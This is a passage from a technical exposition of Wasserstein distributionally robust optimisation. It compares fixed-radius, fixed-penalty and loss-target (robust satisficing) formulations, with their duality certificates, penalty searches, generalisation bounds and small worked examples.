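
Conversely, every fixed-radius solution also solves the fixed-penalty problem for some penalty, even without convexity. Let $\theta^*$ solve the fixed-radius problem with budget $\rho$, and let $\lambda^*$ be its multiplier. The pair $(\theta^*, \lambda^*)$ minimises $\lambda\rho + \Phi(\theta, \lambda)$ over both variables, so $\theta^*$ minimises $\Phi(\theta, \lambda^*)$ over $\theta$. A trainer who knew $\lambda^*$ could use it as the fixed penalty, although that problem might have other solutions too.

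Training a neural network usually ends near a stationary point. If the worst-case destinations are unique and $\hat\rho > 0$, a stationary point of the fixed-penalty problem is also stationary for the fixed-radius problem at its achieved budget, because the gradient of either objective is the average of $\nabla_\theta \ell$ at those destinations. This guarantees little, since a shared stationary point can be a minimum of one objective and a maximum of the other, as $\theta = 1$ is in the example.

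### The achieved budget as a certificate

Even when a penalty matches no fixed-radius problem, the trained model has an exact worst-case loss at one radius. Let $\hat z_i$ be the worst-case destination of example $z_i$ at penalty $\gamma$. The achieved budget is

$$\hat\rho(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(z_i, \hat z_i).$$

Each surrogate equals $\ell(\theta; \hat z_i) - \gamma\, c(z_i, \hat z_i)$. Averaging and adding back the penalty gives

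$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) + \gamma \hat\rho(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; \hat z_i) = \sup_{Q:\, \mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P_n, Q) \le \hat\rho(\theta)} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

The second equality holds because the moved dataset lies in the ball, so the supremum is at least that dataset's average loss, and by weak duality the supremum is at most the left-hand side. A trainer can thus compute the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball by averaging the loss at the points the ascent has already found.

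At any other budget $\rho$, the average surrogate plus $\gamma\rho$ is still an upper bound, but usually a loose one. For $a = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$ in the first example, the average surrogate is 2.

| Radius | Budget | Certificate, $2 + 2\rho$ | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

A trainer can get a tight certificate at a radius of 0.5 without retraining. Evaluating the same model with a penalty of 3 gives an average surrogate of 1.5, and adding $3 \times 0.25$ gives the exact value, 2.25. This certifies the model at the chosen radius, although training may have optimised it for a different radius.

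All of this requires the true maximum for every example. If gradient ascent stops early or at a poor local maximum, the computed surrogate is too low and may not be an upper bound. The trainer can correct for early stopping, but only when $\gamma$ is above the concavity threshold. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss minus the penalty at the point where ascent stops, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient with respect to the data. With squared Euclidean cost, the shortfall is at most $\lVert g \rVert^2 / (4\gamma - 2L)$, and adding that amount for each example restores the guarantee.

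### From the training data to new data

The identity concerns a ball around the training data. Sinha and colleagues extend the certificate to a ball around the true distribution $P$. For losses between $-M$ and $M$ and a given $\gamma$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_{Q:\, \mathrm{OT}_c(P, Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) + e_n(t)$$

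for every model $\theta$ and every budget $\rho$ at once. At $\rho = \hat\rho(\theta)$, the first two terms on the right are the exact worst-case loss around the training data. The paper gives the error term as

$$e_n(t) = \gamma b_1 \sqrt{\frac{M}{n}} \int_0^1 \sqrt{\log N(Mu)}\, du + b_2 M \sqrt{\frac{t}{n}},$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are unspecified constants. The covering number $N(r)$ counts how many loss functions it takes to approximate every loss in the family to within $r$ at all data points.

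The factor $\gamma\sqrt{M}$ looks like a mistake. Multiplying the loss and the penalty by ten makes every other term in the bound ten times larger, but makes this one about 32 times larger. The standard argument gives a factor of $M$ instead, because changing a loss by at most $r$ everywhere changes its surrogate by at most $r$, whatever the penalty. With either factor, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a model with $d$ parameters whose loss is Lipschitz in them, the error grows as $\sqrt{d}$, up to constants.

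A companion theorem shows that the achieved budget carries over to new data when the loss is smooth and the penalty is above the concavity threshold. The average transport cost on the training examples differs from its expected value under $P$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the sample is large relative to the number of parameters, the adversary would therefore move new examples about as far, on average, as it moved the training examples.

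Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use. They suggest applying duality to a test set instead. For any $\gamma$ and $\rho$, the average surrogate on the test examples plus $\gamma\rho$ bounds the worst-case loss over the ball of radius $\rho$ around those examples. The bound also covers attacks that move each example by a cost of at most $\rho$. It has no statistical error because it concerns only that test set.

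A test set can also support a claim about the true distribution. If losses lie between 0 and 1, so do the surrogates. If the model and penalty were also chosen without looking at the test set, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.012 to the certificate for 10,000 test examples at 95% confidence. This margin doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and the bound holds for all budgets at once.

Sinha and colleagues plotted the certificate from the training data alongside the worst-case loss on test data, for the small network on synthetic points and for the digit network. They traced the test curve by attacking the test data with a range of penalties, since by the identity above each penalty yields one achieved budget and the exact worst-case loss there. The certificate was almost tight near the budget achieved in training and was still an upper bound at the other budgets shown. But the plots omit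 the error term $e_n(t)$, so they show how well the surrogate carries over to new examples, not how tight the full bound is. They also repeated the digit plot with half the penalty, where neither curve is guaranteed to be correct because more of the inner problems are non-concave.

### Searching for the penalty that gives a chosen radius

A trainer who needs a particular radius can search for the penalty that produces it. The simplest method is to train a model, measure its achieved budget, and then raise the penalty if the budget is above the target or lower it if the budget is below. Ten rounds of bisection narrow the range of penalties about a thousandfold. Each round is a complete training run. Sinha and colleagues' runs took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, so ten rounds would take 50 to 100 times as long. Starting each run from the previous model should reduce the total time.

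If losses lie between 0 and $M$, the search can start with an upper limit of $M/\rho$ on the multiplier for budget $\rho$, because $\lambda\rho$ cannot exceed the worst-case loss. For losses up to 1 and a budget of 0.01, this limit is 100. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) derives a narrower range for small radii, with an upper end 16 times the lower end. Both ends are inversely proportional to the radius, but they depend on a constant that the trainer would have to estimate. Beyond the critical radius, the multiplier is zero.

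Researchers also use such searches for Sinkhorn ambiguity sets. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) works with a fixed penalty and recommends bisection to recover the constrained problem, citing an algorithm from *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021). *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) searches over the multiplier because standard modelling software cannot represent its problem directly, even though it is jointly convex. It uses golden-section search, which compares objective values and takes about 15 steps to narrow the multiplier's range by a factor of 1,000. Each step solves a conic program (a type of convex problem) in which the number of variables grows with the square of the planning horizon.

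For models with a linear score, Blanchet and colleagues sketch a line search over $\lambda$ that solves for $\theta$ at each value and may be faster than updating both together. At moderate budgets, their objective is strongly convex in $\theta$ for each fixed $\lambda$, though not always in both jointly. The line search should therefore need on the order of $1/a$ steps to reach an error of $a$, up to logarithmic factors, though they do not prove this rate. The guarantee for joint updates is on the order of $1/a^2$ steps.

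Bisection relies on the achieved radius falling as the penalty rises. A convex loss ensures this by making $h$ convex, so the slope of $h$ can only flatten as the penalty rises. In the concave example above, lowering the penalty from 2.7 to 1.2 also reduces the achieved radius, from 1.23 to 0.74, because training switches to flatter models. Penalties of 3, 2 and 1 all give an achieved radius of exactly 1, with solutions $\theta = 1.5$, $1$ and $0.5$ respectively. At that radius, $\theta = 1.5$ and $\theta = 0.5$ are optimal, but $\theta = 1$ is the worst model in the family. A trainer can therefore hit the target radius without solving the fixed-radius problem.

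### Updating the penalty during training

The trainer can avoid training many models by adjusting the penalty $\lambda$ during training, as Blanchet and colleagues do for linear models. After each batch, $\lambda$ changes by the achieved budget minus the target, multiplied by a step size $\eta$. This is gradient descent on the dual objective, whose derivative in $\lambda$ is the target budget minus the achieved one. In the first example, with $a = 1$, a target radius of 0.5 and $\eta = 1$, $\lambda$ rises from 2 to 2.75, 2.83 and 2.88 as it approaches 3. If training then raises $a$ to 1.5, the achieved radius at $\lambda = 3$ jumps to 1, and the updates move $\lambda$ towards 4.5.

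Blanchet and colleagues propose larger steps for the multiplier $\lambda$ than for the model parameters $\theta$, so that $\lambda$ stays close to its best value for the current model. In the concave example, simultaneous descent has an advantage over bisection because the pair $\theta = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ is a saddle point of the dual objective for a target radius of 1, and a small disturbance is enough to move training away from it.

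Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, use the same derivative with an entropic surrogate, which they estimate from random points near each example. They prove that the multiplier can be restricted to a bounded interval, which their convergence analysis needs. The sampling can take a lot of computation. In one of their problems, each data point is a matrix of interaction costs between the edges of a graph. With 350 edges, 100 examples and 10 random points per example, a full gradient requires about 122 million random numbers, so they use small batches.

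Batches cause another difficulty, because the radius limits an average over the whole dataset. A batch of unusually vulnerable examples should get more than an equal share of the budget. For their small-radius approximation, Bai and colleagues give each batch the radius

$$\varepsilon_B = \varepsilon\, \frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

where $\Upsilon_B$ and $\Upsilon$ are the root-mean-square gradient norms in the batch and in the full training set. If the network did not change between equal-sized batches, the batch budgets $\varepsilon_B^2$ would average exactly $\varepsilon^2$. Because it does change, they re-estimate $\Upsilon$ before each batch, which with 40,000 training images means 4,000 extra gradients every time.

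The target radius may also require a penalty below the concavity threshold. With squared Euclidean cost, each example moves a distance equal to the gradient norm at its destination divided by $2\gamma$. If no gradient norm exceeds $G$, every penalty above the threshold $L/2$ gives an achieved radius below $G/L$. For logistic regression with fixed labels, $G = \lVert w \rVert$ and $L = \lVert w \rVert^2/4$, so the limit is $4/\lVert w \rVert$, which is 0.2 for a weight vector of norm 20. If the target for that classifier is 0.5, the updates will push $\lambda$ below the threshold, where gradient ascent may miss the worst destination. The measured radius could then match the target while the true worst-case loss at that radius is higher than the computed loss.

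## Setting a loss target instead of a radius or a penalty

A radius is in units of the data, and a penalty is in units of loss per unit of transport cost. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2021) proposes a parameter in units of loss alone. The user chooses an acceptable expected loss $\tau$, a little above the lowest average training loss. The training objective is to find the model whose expected loss rises above $\tau$ most slowly as the data distribution moves away from the training data. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good enough result instead of searching for the best one.

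### The smallest slope that meets the target

The robust satisficing problem is

$$\min_{\theta,\; k \ge 0} \; k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] \le \tau + k\, W_1(Q, \hat P_n) \ \text{ for every distribution } Q.$$

When $Q = \hat P_n$, the distance is zero, so the average training loss must be at most $\tau$, and the target can't be below the minimum training loss. Under any other distribution, the expected loss may exceed the target by at most $k$ per unit of distance from $\hat P_n$. If $k = 0.5$, a shift of distance 0.2 can raise the expected loss to at most $\tau + 0.1$. Long and colleagues call the smallest possible $k$ the fragility.

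For a fixed model and slope, the constraint says that $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - k\,W_1(Q, \hat P_n)$ never exceeds $\tau$. The largest value of that difference is the worst case in the fixed-penalty problem with $\gamma = k$, which equals the average robust surrogate loss. The infinitely many constraints therefore reduce to one:

$$\min_{\theta,\; k \ge 0} \; k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_k(\theta; z_i) \le \tau.$$

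*On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing* (Wang, Ran and colleagues, 2025) extends this to other exponents, with $k$ multiplying $W_p^p$. The fixed-radius problem uses the same quantities but minimises $k\rho$ plus the average surrogate. Both problems can therefore be solved with the same convex programs, and they are equally hard to solve when the model is a neural network.

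For a single model with loss $z^2$, data with mean square 1 and squared distance as the cost, the average surrogate is $k/(k-1)$. Setting this equal to the target $\tau$ gives a slope of $k = \tau/(\tau - 1)$.

| Target $\tau$ | Slope $k$ | Achieved radius | Worst-case loss at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.1 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The target limits only the loss on the training data. After a shift, the loss can exceed the target, and the last column shows by how much.

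### Fixing a distance, a price or a loss

We can draw each model's worst-case loss as a curve over the budget, as in the proof by tangent lines. A user who fixes a radius compares the heights of these curves at one budget. A user who fixes a penalty draws the lowest line of that slope that stays on or above each curve, then compares the lines' intercepts on the vertical axis. A user who sets a target fixes the intercept at $\tau$, and training picks the model whose curve fits under the flattest line from that point. Once the user chooses the radius, the penalty or the target, the data and the trained model determine the other two.

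The three problems are familiar forms of regularisation for linear models with the hinge or logistic loss when $p = 1$, the features are unbounded and the labels are fixed.

| User fixes | Training problem |
|---|---|
| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Minimise average loss $+\; \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*$ |
| Penalty $\gamma$ | Minimise average loss subject to $\lVert w \rVert_* \le \gamma$ |
| Target $\tau$ | Minimise $\lVert w \rVert_*$ subject to average loss $\le \tau$ |

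Long and colleagues suggest setting the target as a multiple of the minimum training loss, for instance 1.1 times. With this target, unlike with a fixed penalty, multiplying the loss by ten leaves the model unchanged, and so does measuring distances in centimetres instead of metres, which changes only $k$. But the user still has to choose a transport cost. A multiple also doesn't work for a neural network that fits its training data perfectly, because the minimum training loss is zero and so is any multiple of it. The user can instead add a fixed amount to the minimum training loss, but has to choose an amount that suits the scale of the loss.

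A trainer who can solve the fixed-penalty problem can find the slope $k$ by bisection, raising it when the lowest average surrogate is above $\tau$ and lowering it otherwise. Increasing $k$ never increases the lowest average surrogate, so the search works even for non-convex losses if the trainer solves each problem exactly. Searching for a penalty that achieves a given radius is not guaranteed to work, even under that condition. The result is normally a fixed-penalty solution with $\gamma = k$, and its achieved radius changes with the model in the same way.

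### The advocates' case

Long and colleagues argue that people find a target easier to state than a distance between distributions. A planner may know that a cost 10% above the current optimum is affordable without knowing what a radius of 0.3 means. Long and colleagues also point out that cross-validation, the usual way to choose a radius, is difficult with little data. A firm that plans weekly from one year of records has at most 52 samples.

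The argument is convincing for budgets and costs, but it covers only what the user gives up. The planner learns how much protection the extra 10% provides only after solving the problem, and that protection is measured by a slope, in loss per unit of distance. Someone who needs protection against a particular shift still has to work out how far away that shift is.

Long and colleagues also argue that setting a target excludes no distribution. A fixed-radius problem limits the loss only for distributions inside the ball, and they write the limit outside it as infinity. Satisficing lets the loss exceed the target somewhat inside the ball in return for a finite limit under every distribution.

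The tangent bound from duality also applies to the fixed-radius solution, which weakens this contrast. If that solution has multiplier $\lambda$, its expected loss outside the ball rises by at most $\lambda$ per unit of budget, so it meets the satisficing constraint with slope $\lambda$ and a target equal to its average surrogate. The limit can also be uninformative far from the data. For losses between 0 and 1, a target of 0.2 and a slope of 0.5 give a limit above 1 at any distance beyond 1.6, and every model meets that limit.

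### Guarantees for new and shifted data

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, set $\tau$ to $1 + \alpha$ times the minimum training loss, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. Let $r_n$ be a radius at which the ball contains the true distribution $P$ with the required confidence, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant that holds for all models. If $J$ is the lowest achievable expected loss under $P$ and $\hat\theta$ the trained model, then with that confidence

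$$\frac{\tau}{1 + \alpha} - L r_n \;\le\; J \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\hat\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \tau + k r_n.$$

The lower end of the interval follows from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound and holds however the trainer chose the model, since $\tau/(1+\alpha)$ is just the minimum training loss. Li and colleagues nevertheless count the two-sided interval as an advantage over the fixed-radius certificate, which gives only an upper bound.

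They also prove that $k \le L$. The lowest training loss is at most $\tau$, and the loss of the model that attains it rises by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so a slope of $L$ is always feasible.

Suppose now that the model is used under a distribution $P'$ at $W_1$-distance $D$ from $P$, and let $J'$ be the lowest achievable loss there. Li and colleagues bound the excess loss by

$$\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\ell(\hat\theta; Z)] - J' \;\le\; \alpha J' + (2 + \alpha) L D + (2 + \alpha) L r_n.$$

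The middle term comes from the shift and grows in proportion to its distance. The last term suffers from the curse of dimensionality because it depends on $r_n$, which is of order $n^{-1/m}$ in $m > 2$ dimensions. In the earlier example of 1,000 ten-dimensional normal draws, $r_n$ is above 0.74. For that example, with $L = 1$, $J' = 1$, a tolerance of 10% and a shift of 0.1, the bound is at least 1.86, and more than four fifths of it is sampling error.

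Every term in the bound grows with the tolerance, so the bound is lowest at $\alpha = 0$, which is ordinary training. It cannot show that a higher target helps, because the proof replaces $k$ with $L$, which discards the benefit of a flatter slope.

In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, the same three researchers and Xiaojie Mao remove both defects for bounded data and bounded losses. They set the target to the minimum training loss plus an amount $\Delta$. The table omits sampling errors of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the difference $J - J'$, which is the same for every method.

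| Training | Bound on excess loss after a shift of distance $D$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | $L D$ |
| Radius $\varepsilon$ | $L \max(D - \varepsilon, 0) + \Lambda(\varepsilon)$ |
| Target | $k D + \Delta$ |

Here $\Lambda(\varepsilon)$ is the most that a shift of up to $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss of the best model for the original distribution. A radius reduces the distance that counts toward the bound, while a target reduces the loss added per unit of distance. Neither is certain to improve on ordinary training. If the loss of the best model for the original distribution is as steep as $L$ allows, $\Lambda(\varepsilon)$ can equal $L\varepsilon$, and using a radius doesn't improve the bound. A target with $L = 1$, $k = 0.6$ and $\Delta = 0.05$ gives a better bound than ordinary training only for shifts larger than 0.125.

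The choice also depends on what the user knows about the shift. The paper favours a radius when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, since the size can serve directly as the radius. A target can do better when the user knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. In simulations of stores facing higher demand, such users had lower total costs with a target if ordering stock in advance was cheap. The advantage narrowed as advance orders became more expensive, and eventually reversed when the user overestimated the shift.

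### The regression experiment

Li and colleagues compared the two settings on synthetic data. They generated responses as a linear function of normally distributed features plus noise, and trained with the absolute loss. The transport cost was the Euclidean distance between features, and the response was not allowed to change.

With ten features and no shift between the training and test data, models trained with a loss target did better than ordinarily trained models on small samples, but the advantage shrank as the sample grew. The comparison with a radius used two features, whose coefficients were 2 and −1 in the training data and 1.8 and −0.9 in the test data. The errors in the table are mean squared errors on the test data.

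| | Radius | Target, relative to minimum training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best setting | About 0.215 | About 1.285 |
| Better than ordinary training | Below 0.24 | Below 1.4 |
| Error within 15% of the best setting | Up to 0.30 | 0.125 |

The lowest errors of the two methods were similar. Li and colleagues conclude that a target needs less precise tuning.

The evidence for that comes from one synthetic design that suits both methods. The shift shrinks both coefficients by 10%, and a norm penalty also shrinks coefficients. Li and colleagues say they chose such shifts because both methods tend to give smoother parameters. If the coefficients had grown instead, shrinking them would have done harm. The shift also changes the distribution of the responses. The transport cost is infinite when responses change, so the test distribution is infinitely far from the training distribution, and neither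 method gives a guarantee for it.

The 15% is also hard to interpret, because the target looks more or less forgiving depending on whether we count from zero or from the minimum training loss. Fifteen percent of 1.285 is 0.19, but 15% of the tolerance, 0.285, is 0.04.

### The same models on another scale

In this regression problem, both methods produce the same set of models. Li and colleagues show that every target has a matching radius that gives the same coefficients, which explains why the methods' best errors are similar. The methods differ in how their settings are spaced along that set. When Li and colleagues plotted the matching radius against the target, the curve was concave and flattened as the target approached 1.6 times the minimum training loss. On the flat part, a wide range of targets corresponds to a narrow range of radii, so a small error in the radius gives a very different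 model.

The reverse is true for small tolerances. The training loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small radius raises it roughly in proportion to the radius squared. If a radius of 0.1 corresponds to a tolerance of 4%, a radius of 0.05 corresponds to about 1%, and a grid of targets in steps of 5% would skip both.

Wang and colleagues prove the correspondence for all losses that are convex in the parameters, if the set of allowed parameters is convex too. Let $k^*(\tau)$ be the smallest slope at target $\tau$. The fixed-radius problem with budget $\rho$ minimises $\tau + \rho\, k^*(\tau)$ over $\tau$. Since $k^*$ is convex, a given target is the minimiser when

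$$\rho = -\frac{1}{\text{slope of } k^* \text{ at } \tau}.$$

In the squared-loss example, $k^* = \tau/(\tau - 1)$ has slope $-1/(\tau - 1)^2$, which gives $\rho = (\tau - 1)^2$ and a radius of $\tau - 1$, as in the first table. Any bound proved for one method therefore applies to the other once the user converts the setting. Wang and colleagues still find differences in practice, which they attribute to how users choose the setting.

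That may also explain why a cross-validated target generally did better than a cross-validated radius on well-known supervised-learning datasets. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) reports this result from earlier work by Sim and others. For convex losses, the target can't offer better models than the radius, so the difference more likely comes from the list of candidate values.

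The spacing can be so uneven that a radius is useless in practice. Long and colleagues describe a firm that stocks several locations before demand is known. Ordering in advance costs 1 per unit, an emergency order costs 2, and the only recorded demand is zero. Suppose there are ten locations with demand of up to 40 each, and distance is the total change in demand across locations. With a $W_1$-ball, the best order is nothing for radii below 200 and 40 units per location for radii above it. At exactly 200, any order from 0 to 40 units per location is optimal, as long as it is the same at every location. A target of 100 leads to an order of 10 units per location. All targets between 0 and 400 correspond to the radius 200, so a search over radii would almost never find the orders between 0 and 40 units.

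Long and colleagues use this example to argue that the two methods have different solutions, but they compare the target with a limit on each single outcome, the case $p = \infty$. With a $W_1$-ball, the solutions coincide in theory, but the target has a practical advantage. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* gives a similar case, in which the loss is $|1 - \theta z|$, $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, and all the data are at 1. Every radius below 1 gives $\theta = 1$, while setting the target $\Delta$ above the minimum loss of zero gives $\theta = 1 - \Delta$.

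Without convexity, a target can select solutions that no radius selects. Wang and colleagues give an example with three items, of which the user must choose at least one. For radii up to 1, the worst-case costs of three possible choices are

- $-2 + 7\varepsilon$ for items 1 and 2,
- $-1 + 5.5\varepsilon$ for items 1 and 3,
- $3\varepsilon$ for item 3 alone.

The first choice has the lowest worst-case loss up to a radius of 0.5, and the last has the lowest above it, so no radius selects the pair of items 1 and 3. A target of −0.5, however, does select this pair, because its slope is 5, compared with 5.5 for items 1 and 2, and item 3 alone misses the target. The extra solutions that a target can select are not always good. In the earlier family of losses that is concave in $\theta$, a target of 5 selects $\theta = 1$, which has the highest worst-case loss in the family at the radius it achieves.

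### Keeping a ball and limiting the loss outside it

A user may want a firm limit for plausible shifts and a softer one for larger shifts. Liu, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Globalized Distributionally Robust Counterpart*, keep a $W_1$-ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and require that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] \le \tau + \gamma \cdot (\text{distance from } Q \text{ to the ball}) \quad \text{for every distribution } Q.$$

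Inside the ball the distance is zero, so the expected loss may not exceed $\tau$. Outside, it may exceed $\tau$ by at most $\gamma$ per unit of distance from the ball. If the user fixes $\gamma$ and wants the lowest possible $\tau$, duality turns the problem into

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{0 \le \lambda \le \gamma} \Big\{ \lambda\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_\lambda(\theta; z_i) \Big\}.$$

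The only change from the fixed-radius problem is the upper limit on the multiplier, which adds almost no computation. If the limit is above the optimal multiplier in the fixed-radius problem, it has no effect. If it forces $\lambda = \gamma$, the term $\lambda\varepsilon$ is constant and the model solves the fixed-penalty problem. Wang and colleagues prove that for convex problems the globalised versions have the same solutions as the originals, so the second setting gives the user another way to choose among those solutions.

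Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten stores that can ship stock to one another, using 20 past demand samples and a ball of radius 2. Under shifted distributions at a distance of 6 from the data, second-stage costs exceeded the target by 16% for the fixed-radius plan, 7.5% for the globalised plan with $\gamma = 32$ and 1% for the one with $\gamma = 30$. The test favours the globalised plans because they chose the shifted distributions to be the worst ones for the fixed-radius plan. They also measured each plan against its own target.

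The user can instead fix both $\tau$ and the ball, then minimise $\gamma$. When the ball has radius zero, this is robust satisficing. Here Liu and colleagues gave all plans the same target, 8% above the lowest average cost on the past samples. The table shows how far total cost exceeded the target, and negative numbers mean it was below the target.

| Distance from the data | No ball | Ball of radius 2 | Ball of radius 5 |
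|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | −1.1% | −2.8% |
| 8 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12.4% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| 30 | 19.9% | 20.3% | 21.0% |

The ball improves protection against nearby shifts and slightly weakens it against distant ones. This time Liu and colleagues chose the worst shifts for the plan without a ball, so the test design does not explain that plan's small advantage at a distance of 30.
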